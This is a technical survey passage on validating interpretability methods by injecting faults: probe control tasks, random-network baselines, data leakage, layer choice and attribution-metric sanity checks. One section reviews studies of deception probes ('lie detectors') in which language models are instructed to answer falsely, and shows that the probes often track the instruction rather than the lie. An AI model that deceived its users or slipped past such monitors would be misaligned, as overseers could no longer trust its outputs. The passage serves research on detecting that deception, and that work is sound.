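Many studies instead draw a new random label for every example. Nothing in the training set then predicts the test labels, so even a probe that memorises the whole training set will score at chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's labels are random but consistent, so a probe that memorises them can score above chance on the test set. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends selectivity but describes a control task as random labels on inputs, without mentioning that the labels must be consistent.

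The fresh shuffle is still useful because a score well above chance would reveal certain errors in the evaluation code. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes with shuffled labels averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 on three vision-language models, while probes with real labels reached 0.99. But some studies conclude too much from such results. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a flexible attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from the model's activations with 88% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 32%. The attention probe scored at chance on random labels, and the paper concludes that it reads out the model's answer without doing extra computation. However, if each question had its own random label, a probe that solved the questions itself would also have failed, because no computation could predict the labels.

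A milder fault makes only some of the labels false. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) flipped up to half of the training labels in 113 datasets and kept the test labels correct. They wanted to compare kinds of probe, but the design also suits testing accuracy as a metric. Flipping the test labels too would mix damage to the probe with errors in measuring it. If a probe is right 95% of the time and 10% of the test labels are randomly wrong, its measured accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, although the probe is no worse. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a probe can learn them. If annotators mark every long answer as true, a probe that detects length will score well on test labels with the same error.

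### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at random tasks. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$, which measures how much the representation $R$ reveals about the property $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

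$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction loss. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the lowest-loss probe they can find, however complex.

By the same argument, the claim that information is present in the activations is almost uninformative. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Random networks usually meet this condition too. A simple probe can add evidence that the information is easy to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

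Their alternative damages the representation and leaves the labels alone. A control function $c$ removes the context from an activation and keeps only the identity of the word. The gain is

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

which is the information that context adds. For parts of speech, they estimated a higher value for BERT, a language model from Google, than for the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT came out ahead in all the languages, but by at most 12%. Very high accuracy on parts of speech may therefore reflect mostly which words are present.

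The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% accuracy on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The representation helps the probe predict random labels by identifying the word, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the model, and selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

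### Probes on random networks

Control tasks change the labels but leave the target model intact, so they can't show whether training put the information there. Hewitt and Liang also tested for this by replacing ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones on top of the same word embeddings. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on the untrained layers and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy barely detected the loss of what the layers had learned. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. On grammatical relations, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 79.9%, so whether accuracy detects this fault depends on the property being probed.

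The introduction to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a more extreme example. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with entirely random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The analysis deliberately omitted a correction for multiple comparisons, which, according to the paper, should remove the correlations. The probe would still succeed, because even random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

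The appendix turns the example into a formal test. The tester trains probes on $B$ random versions of the network and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the trained one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the accuracy on the trained network, and $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$ is the accuracy on random network $b$. With $B = 100$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$. The study applied the test to three properties.

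| Property | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better, by a wide margin | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer's lead much larger than against random networks | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings much better | Final layers significantly better |

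For sentiment, a p-value above 0.05 means that at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one. The small sample may have contributed to this result, since each probe had to learn 768 weights from about 900 texts. The number of random networks also limits the test. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 12 layers of BERT requires p-values below $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$, which would take at least 239 random networks.

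The random networks in the geography experiment kept their trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but random networks differ so little from each other that the gap at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations. The model learns some geography in its layers, but most of the information the probe uses was already in the embeddings.

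These models have at most 110 million and 160 million parameters. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in trained and random versions of three larger models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The trained and random versions had average scores of 0.801 and 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. The metric clearly detected the fault, but the study used only one random version of each model and searched for features instead of using an ordinary probe. No published study appears to have run the random-network test on probes for truth or deception, although it would only require feeding the same texts to a random copy of the model.

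### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, and fault injection is better suited to testing for some than others.

| Failure | Example with a probe | Can fault injection expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A lucky choice of test examples, or the best of many layers | Yes. Repeated shuffles or random networks show how high a score chance can produce |
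| Misspecification | The information is present in a form that a linear probe can't read | Not through damage. Planting a known signal of that form would expose the gap |
| Non-identifiability | Every lie in the data also disobeys an instruction, so two explanations fit equally well | Partly. Data that separate the two will expose it, but only if the tester thinks of the rival explanation |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher takes readable information as proof that the model learned or uses it | Yes, if the fault destroys what the claim is about and the score stays high |

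The study treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four, because more data of the same kind won't resolve it. The study's sentiment example combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim.

### The same text in training and test sets

Suppose a probe is right on 70% of new texts, but 20% of the test texts also occur in the training set, where the probe has memorised their labels. Its measured accuracy is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. To detect this leak, the tester has to give all copies of a text the same random label. Accuracy is then $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, compared with 0.5 if there were no leak. Shuffling the labels separately for each example would miss the leak, because the two copies of a text would get unrelated labels and accuracy would fall to 0.5.

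*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a real leak found in a similar way. Probes reached an AUC near 1.0 even in control conditions that should have been uninformative. Short or formulaic responses had produced identical activation vectors, some of which were on both sides of the split. Keeping each cluster of near-duplicates on one side removed the leak.

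Training and test sets can overlap even when they share no identical texts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studies probes that detect false answers to questions about scientists. An ordinary random split can put different questions about the same person in both sets.

| Model and detector | People kept apart | Questions split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, small neural network | 0.765 | 0.904 |
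| Llama, perturbation method | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral, small neural network | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, perturbation method | 0.824 | 0.846 |

The leak helped the neural network far more than the other detector, and on Mistral it reversed their ranking. Someone choosing a detector by its score on the random split would have picked the one that does much worse on new people. The paper's text gives 0.730 for the first figure and says the comparison was not finished for Mistral.

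Leaks can also lower accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) used examples that came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, each test example resembled a training example with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56.

Leakage between training and test data sometimes has little effect on the average score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested probes on positions from the same sequence as the training positions, on a separate stretch of that sequence, and on different sequences. The median share of variance explained was 0.986, 0.970 and 0.976, respectively. For one process, however, the probe's performance fell steadily as a parameter rose, but only under the two stricter splits. Splitting by person, document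 or sequence takes almost no extra work, so a small average effect is little reason to skip it.

### Cues in the wording

Labels may also correlate with the wording of the texts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a test set in which a classifier using only word counts predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to one class, and "write" and "message" to the other. With shuffled labels the same classifier scored 0.515, so shuffling the labels does not reveal this fault. The natural check is to train a classifier on the text alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may still be reading something deeper than wording, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence of that.

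Test examples whose cues point to the wrong answer are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right on all three of the study's scales for 60% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for three classifiers that saw only the text. The probes had therefore learned more than the cues that the text classifiers could use.

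### Lie detectors that follow instructions

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the most thorough test of this kind on probes for truth and deception. They had three language models answer factual questions, both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther, and checked that the assistant was right and the character wrong. In these data the system prompt alone reveals the label. To remove this cue, the team placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a set in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. The model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the correct answer comes in round ones.

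The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight published probes and for the team's own. A value below 0.5 means a probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
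| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The team's data, with some instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five probes score well in the first column. Two of them fail when the prompt cue is removed, and two more fail when truth and obedience conflict. The new probe's perfect score on disobedient answers is unsurprising, because its training data deliberately broke the link between truth and obedience. Its result under the shared prompt is better evidence. But even passing every planned test is not enough to show that a probe is reliable. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the disobedience test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.171 under the shared prompt, so some cue that the team didn't identify must be involved.

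Whether a probe passes also depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say as a lie. A probe that tracks what the current character believes fails under this definition, though it may be detecting something real.

To isolate the effect of the instruction, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted responses that stated nothing true or false. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions still distinguished which instruction came before. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance, while the training data explained only 2.5%. It concludes that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but given the other two studies, they may instead detect the instruction. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026)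 ran the test with only honest texts, chosen because they share surface features with deceptive ones. Two published probes raised false alarms on them.

### The wrong layer

The layer that gives the highest probe accuracy does not always represent the property best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy even if that layer represented grammar no better. Comparing each layer with the embeddings and with a random network would show this.

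Testing more layers also increases the chance that at least one passes by luck. With 21 independent layers and a 5% threshold, this would happen 66% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but reporting only the best layer still exaggerates the result.

Yen's study shows how much a probe's performance can depend on the choice of layer. Yen trained a probe to recognise when a text contradicts what Qwen2.5-7B has memorised, then applied it to biographies containing an altered year. The probe had to separate 108 claims in which the model restored the true year from 62 in which it copied the false one. Its AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. Selecting the layer by accuracy on the original data gave layer 20, where the AUROC was 0.63.

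Untrained random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same claims at layer 28. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the score at layer 28 was better than those of random directions, and that advantage disappeared when Yen drew the directions to match the spread of the claims' activations. Probes trained directly on the claims scored at least 0.98 at every layer, which suggests that almost any difference between two such small groups is easy to find.

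*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) ran the same control on six models and found that random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so the average over all directions is 0.5 on any data, and only the spread is informative. The study reports a narrow spread, but it used ten random directions per layer, compared with Yen's 1,000.

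### The wrong token

Gupta and colleagues point out that some deception probes use activations from only the last token and others from the whole response, and that averaging over a long response can dilute the signal from a lie confined to a few words. They complain that researchers seldom test how much the choice of tokens matters.

Probing the wrong token position can make a good probe look useless. Yen's software accidentally inserted the start-of-text token twice, and the probe for a Mistral model scored 0.534. Correcting the error changed the selected layer and the score. Printing the exact tokens the model receives, with the probed token marked, would catch such an error.

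The opposite error, in which probing the wrong token raises accuracy, is harder to notice. If the probed token comes after the model has written "Yes" or "No", the probe may only be detecting that word. Its accuracy can then be very high, while a probe trained on shuffled labels still scores at chance. Training a classifier on only the probed token and its position would expose the problem, as would moving the probe to a token before the answer. No published study appears to have deliberately moved a probe to the wrong token and measured how often its accuracy rose.

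## Testing attribution metrics with damaged explanations

A tester can check a probe's predictions against labels, but nobody has labels for how much a pixel or a word contributed to a model's output. Attribution metrics therefore rely on assumptions about what a good explanation looks like. Researchers have tested those assumptions by damaging the target model, the input or the explanation, and only damaging the explanation leaves the correct attribution unchanged.

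### Randomising the model behind a saliency map

An attribution for an image gives every pixel a score, and researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, or saliency map. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, beginning with the output layer, and recomputed the map after each step. If the map stays the same while the model loses everything it has learned, the map can't describe what the model learned. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the score as

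$$q_l = \rho(e, \hat{e}_l)$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}_l$ is the map once randomisation has reached layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a measure of similarity such as rank correlation. A low value is good. The 2018 study concluded that plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, do better than Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on their way back through the network.

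This procedure tests explanation methods on the assumption that the similarity score is valid. Later critics mostly challenged the score, in effect testing the metric. Hedström and colleagues review their objections, many of which come from a 2023 paper by Binder and colleagues.

One objection to randomising a network from the top down is that the lower layers stay intact, and their strongest activations continue to dominate the layers that follow. In networks with skip connections, features also bypass the random layers. A map that barely changes may therefore be correct, because the network itself has changed little. Randomising from the bottom up, or all layers at once, avoids this problem.

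Another objection is that noise scores well. Two unrelated random patterns have a correlation near zero, the best possible score, so a method that outputs fresh random numbers for every model would pass. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage. Preprocessing can also distort the result. The original test rescaled each map by its smallest and largest values, which vary widely between methods, and taking absolute values discards the sign of each contribution.

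Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. The first averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them. On two ImageNet classifiers, this raised the similarity scores of gradient methods and reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 and from 0.50 to 0.46. It also removes noise that a user of the method would actually see. The second repair drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation:

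$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose score falls in bin $b$ of a histogram. Random maps are equally complex before and after, so they score about zero. In the experiments, they scored lower than under the original test but did not always rank last. This version also reversed the 2018 conclusion by placing Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods.

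The second repair is also biased, because the entropy of $B$ bins can't exceed $\log B$. With 100 bins the limit is 4.6, so a method whose maps start at 4.0 can gain at most 15%, while one that starts at 2.0 can gain 130%. A method whose maps start with high entropy may therefore score badly even if it responds strongly to the weights. All the methods in the study changed to some extent under randomisation, so the dispute is about how to rank them, not whether they depend on the model.

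### MetaQuantus and its deliberately bad metrics

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* presents MetaQuantus, a framework that measures whether a metric is stable under slight changes and responds to disruptive ones. It adds noise to an image or multiplies the model's weights by random factors. A disturbance counts as small if the predicted class stays the same and as disruptive if it changes. MetaQuantus then recomputes the explanations and the metric's scores for $N$ images, and repeats this $K$ times.

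The first formula compares the scores before and after:

$$\text{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat{q}, q'_k)$$

Here $\hat{q}$ holds the original scores, $q'_k$ holds the scores after disturbance $k$, and $d$ is the p-value of a Wilcoxon test, which is low if the scores shift consistently in one direction. Small disturbances should give high p-values. Disruptive ones should give low p-values, so for them the framework uses $1 - \text{IAC}$. The second formula looks at $L$ explanation methods together:

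$$\text{IEC} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} U_{ij}$$

For small disturbances, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if method $j$ keeps its rank on image $i$. For disruptive disturbances, it is 1 if the method's score gets worse. Otherwise, it is 0. The overall score is the average of the four results, and a perfect score is 1.

To check the framework, the study built two metrics whose scores don't depend on the model, the image or the explanation. One always returns the same scores, and the other draws new scores from a different distribution after each disturbance. The table gives the results for disturbed images, with the four-way average added.

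| Bad metric | IAC, small | 1 − IAC, disruptive | IEC, small | IEC, disruptive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated scores every time | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Each bad metric fails at least one part, as intended. But the metric that never reacts to anything averages 0.50, which is a useful baseline for the real metrics. The next table shows seven of the ten real metrics tested on ImageNet. The last two columns average the results for disturbed images and disturbed weights.

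| Metric | Overall | Keeps the ranking after small disturbances | Gets worse after disruptive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (deletes the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight randomisation (the 2018 test) | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Sparseness | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
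| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Faithfulness correlation scored below the metric that never reacts. Its score of 0.34 for keeping the ranking is about what chance would give, because a random order of three methods leaves each in its old place a third of the time. The pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object, hardly reacted to disruption. The study attributes this to the size of the labelled region, since even a scattered map will often hit a region that covers much of the image.

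However, the overall score is hard to interpret. If a disturbance causes only random variation in a metric, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a metric with any noise can't get near 1 on the first part. In the ImageNet results, 15 of the 20 values for small disturbances lie between 0.45 and 0.59. Complexity kept the order of the methods every time but scored only about 0.2 on the first part, presumably because its scores all shifted slightly in the same direction.

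The significance test also doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. In one of the two disruptive tests, max-sensitivity got full marks because its scores changed significantly, but they got worse in only 2% of comparisons and improved in nearly all the others.

More fundamentally, MetaQuantus never damages an explanation directly. When a model is scrambled, an attribution that accurately explains the scrambled model still deserves a high faithfulness score. According to the study, nobody can verify how explanation methods behave under disruption, and real metrics should not be expected to reach 1 on the disruption part of the test. The study also includes a warning that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing.

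Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus to compare the 2018 test with their two repaired versions in 16 combinations of data, model and explanation methods. The entropy version scored highest in nine, the averaging version in seven and the original in none. These results support the repairs only modestly, because the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 and many of the gaps were within the variation between runs.

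### Damaging the explanation and leaving the model alone

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran the closest experiment to mutation testing for attribution metrics. They used 13 real tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine quality and spam, with 5 to 57 features each. They trained random forests, gradient boosting models, small neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits of each dataset.

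The study explained each model with four methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one feature to a chosen value in every row and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for other values to produce a curve. Accumulated local effects (ALE) produce a similar curve by adding up changes in the prediction over narrow intervals of the feature. SHAP divides each individual prediction among the features, and LIME fits a simple linear model around each input. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, the study sorted their attributions into 20 bins by feature value and averaged each bin.

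Let $v_{j,k}$ be the height of feature $j$'s curve at its $k$-th point and $s_j$ the standard deviation of those heights, which the study calls the curve's amplitude. The two kinds of damage are

$$\text{noisy height} = v_{j,k} + \sigma s_j\,\varepsilon_{j,k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{permuted height} = v_{j,\pi_j(k)}$$

The first adds noise, with each $\varepsilon_{j,k}$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ set to 0.5, 1 or 2. The second puts the heights in a random order $\pi_j$. If the intact curve shows predicted house prices rising steadily with floor area, the permuted curve has the same effects at the wrong floor areas.

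To confirm that permuting the curves damaged them, the study added up the curves to rebuild the model's predictions and compared the results with its actual predictions on unseen data. The average $R^2$ fell from 0.70 with intact PDP curves to −0.65 with permuted ones, which is much worse than always guessing the average. For SHAP, it fell from 0.80 to −0.42. This check confirms the damage without relying on the five older metrics in the comparison. It is not independent evidence for the sixth, because the study proposes this same $R^2$ as that metric.

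Two of the older metrics compare attributions with the model's behaviour. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, with $\phi$ for the attributions and $s$ for the model's score, they are

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{j \in S}\phi_j,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

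$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets $S$ of features and checks whether sets with larger attributions cause larger drops in the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer used 50 sets, each with 30% of the features, and replaced the features with their training-data averages. Infidelity shifts the input by a small random amount $I$ and measures the error between the output change predicted from the attributions and the actual change, so lower values are better.

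The other three metrics do not compare the attributions with the model's output. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the total attribution, and sparseness is their Gini index, a measure of inequality. Low complexity and high sparseness both mean that a few features receive most of the attribution.

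The results give the share of comparisons in which each metric scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Permuted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictions ($R^2$) | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
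| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Faithfulness correlation did best, averaging 98% over the four kinds of damage. Its lead over the rebuilt predictions is not statistically significant across 13 datasets ($p = 0.37$). The experiment included no harmless changes, so the false-alarm rates are unknown.

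Faithfulness correlation came last of the ten metrics in MetaQuantus, and the different tasks may explain why. In the settings that MetaQuantus compared, the metric replaced between 28 and 128 of an image's thousands of pixels at a time. This may barely change the output, which would leave mostly noise in the correlation. Replacing 30% of the columns in a table has a much larger effect. MetaQuantus also measured whether a metric ranks different methods consistently, which is harder than distinguishing an intact explanation from a ruined copy.

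### Why infidelity misses a permuted curve

Selbæk and Hammer say the 35% arises because infidelity mostly tests the size of attributions, which permutation preserves. They ran no experiment to isolate this, but a small example supports it. Let the model be $s(x) = 2x$, with $x$ equal to −1 or 1 equally often. The average input is 0, so the correct curve is $c(x) = 2x$, which gives an attribution of −2 or 2. Shifting the input by $I$ changes the score by $2I$, so infidelity is $(\phi - 2)^2$ times the average of $I^2$.

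| Explanation | $\phi$ at $x=-1$ | $\phi$ at $x=1$ | Average of $(\phi-2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −2 | 2 | (16 + 0)/2 = 8 |
| Permuted | 2 | −2 | (0 + 16)/2 = 8 |
| Intact plus noise of one amplitude | −2 ± noise | 2 ± noise | 8 + 4 = 12 |

Infidelity gives the correct explanation and its exact opposite the same score because it treats the curve's values as slopes. The curve gives the contribution of $x$ compared with an average input, and infidelity multiplies that number by a small shift. For this reason alone, the intact curve looks wrong at $x = -1$. Infidelity does detect noise, because noise makes attributions larger on average and so raises infidelity. Faithfulness correlation replaces $x$ with its average, which changes the model's output by exactly $2x$, the number that the curve gives.

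The example implies a tie, but the permuted version scored better in about two thirds of cases. Interpolation could explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. Most data points fall between two points of a curve, and their attribution is a weighted average of the heights at those two points. Neighbouring heights are similar on a smooth curve, so averaging changes little, but on a permuted curve they are unrelated and partly cancel, which reduces the average squared attribution by up to a third. Smaller attributions give a lower infidelity.

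Size may also explain another result in the study. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the four explanation methods on the same model, infidelity had a rank correlation of +0.43 with the $R^2$ of the rebuilt predictions, which they read as agreement. They don't say whether they first reversed infidelity's sign. Complexity and sparseness measure concentration in opposite directions, and their correlations over all the data have opposite signs, which suggests that Selbæk and Hammer didn't reverse the sign of any metric. If they didn't, infidelity tended to give better scores to methods that reproduce the model worse. LIME would fit this pattern, since it has the flattest curves and the lowest $R^2$.

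### Should complexity detect an unfaithful explanation?

The damaged version scored better on complexity and sparseness in about two thirds of comparisons. For example, if four features each contribute 1 to a prediction, a correct explanation has an entropy (complexity) of 1.39 and a Gini index (sparseness) of 0. If noise changes the explanation's values to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy falls to 1.21 and the Gini index rises to 0.31. Both scores improve, even though the explanation is now wrong about three of the four features.

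Selbæk and Hammer propose this mechanism. It explains the effect of the noise, but not why permutation, which adds no new values, improved the two scores even more often. The reason may be that real features are correlated. If two features tend to be extreme together, their contributions are large or small together, and each makes up about half the total. Permuting each curve separately breaks this link, so a large contribution is often paired with a small one and makes up most of the total.

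Complexity and sparseness both correctly showed that the damaged attributions were more concentrated. Neither metric uses the model, so neither could detect that the attributions were false. A fair test of how well they measure concentration would spread each attribution over several features and check whether complexity rises and sparseness falls, but the study did not include such a fault.

Benchmark suites often report complexity and sparseness beside faithfulness metrics, and a reader may take an improvement in any of them as a sign of a better explanation. Anyone who averages the scores, or uses sparseness to choose between two methods with similar faithfulness, could reward noise. The figures of 32% and 35% are good evidence against both practices. Selbæk and Hammer still recommend using their own metric beside measures of complexity, because an explanation spread over forty features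 may be accurate but useless to a reader.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

Max-sensitivity detected about 96% of the faults at every level of damage, and Selbæk and Hammer count it among the metrics that track the correct order. But it doesn't compare the explanation with the model's output either, and its success probably comes from the kind of damage. Noise and permutation both make smooth curves jagged, so a small change in the input causes a large change in the explanation. Max-sensitivity would miss faults that keep the curves smooth. An explanation that gives the same attributions for every input would get a perfect stability score. Reversing the sign of every curve makes an explanation wrong about the direction of every effect but leaves max-sensitivity, complexity and sparseness unchanged. This fault is realistic, since Selbæk and Hammer encountered it by accident when they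 read coefficients from the LIME library.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested max-sensitivity and a variant that takes the average change instead of the largest. Their first test used a decision tree trained on synthetic images of simple shapes, whose explanation can be read off the path an input takes through the tree. Both measures gave the perfect score of 0. In the second test, they replaced both the explanations and the model's predictions with random noise. They expected a score of 1, meaning no stability, but the measures gave 0.011 and 0.010.

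Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that neither measure is reliable, because the restriction to nearby inputs hides the instability. This account is incomplete. Under the study's formula, two independent noise maps with $d$ pixels should differ by about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 141 for 10,000 pixels. A result near 0.01 suggests that the software rescaled the differences or reused the same noise for neighbouring inputs. If it reused the noise, the explanation would be stable and a low score would be correct. The expected value of 1 is also questionable, because the formula has no upper limit.

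The 96% and the near-perfect score for noise are compatible because the two studies asked different questions. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether a damaged explanation scores worse than its intact copy, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested whether the score is bad in absolute terms. A metric can pass the first test and fail the second if its scores have no fixed meaning.

Selbæk and Hammer also note that their test may suit some metrics better than others, because they damaged the curves and three of the six metrics then used attributions derived from those curves. Damaging the original SHAP or LIME attributions before the averaging step could change the ranking. The smoothing also removes differences between inputs that share a feature value but differ elsewhere, which SHAP and LIME are partly meant to capture. These limits matter less for the negative results, since a metric that gives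 a permuted curve a better score than the intact one isn't measuring faithfulness in that setting.

### When faithfulness metrics disagree about what is a fault

Damaging an explanation can make it less faithful by one definition and more faithful by another. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight faithfulness metrics and find that they differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, which model responses they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. Some, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, require attributions to match changes in the model's score. Others require the score to fall when the important features are removed, or to stay high when only those features remain.

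A model that recognises negative reviews might add 0.8 to its score if a review contains "awful", "terrible" or both, and 0.1 if it contains "boring". A review with all three words would score 0.9. One explanation might mark "awful" as the important word, and another might mark "boring".

| Explanation | Score with only this word | Loss (sufficiency, low is good) | Score without this word | Drop (comprehensiveness, high is good) |
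|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "boring" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency ranks "awful" first because that word is almost enough to support the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness ranks "boring" first because "terrible" makes up for the loss of "awful". If a tester replaced "awful" with "boring" and called it a fault, sufficiency would detect the fault and comprehensiveness would show an improvement, even though both were calculated correctly.

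Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not errors in measuring one fixed quantity. When an explanation only names a word, readers can't tell whether the prediction depends on that word or whether the word would be enough by itself, and requiring the explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which is meant. That depends on the explanation's purpose, as does whether a change to it is harmless. Doubling every attribution preserves their order and leaves faithfulness correlation unchanged, but it changes infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict exact amounts.

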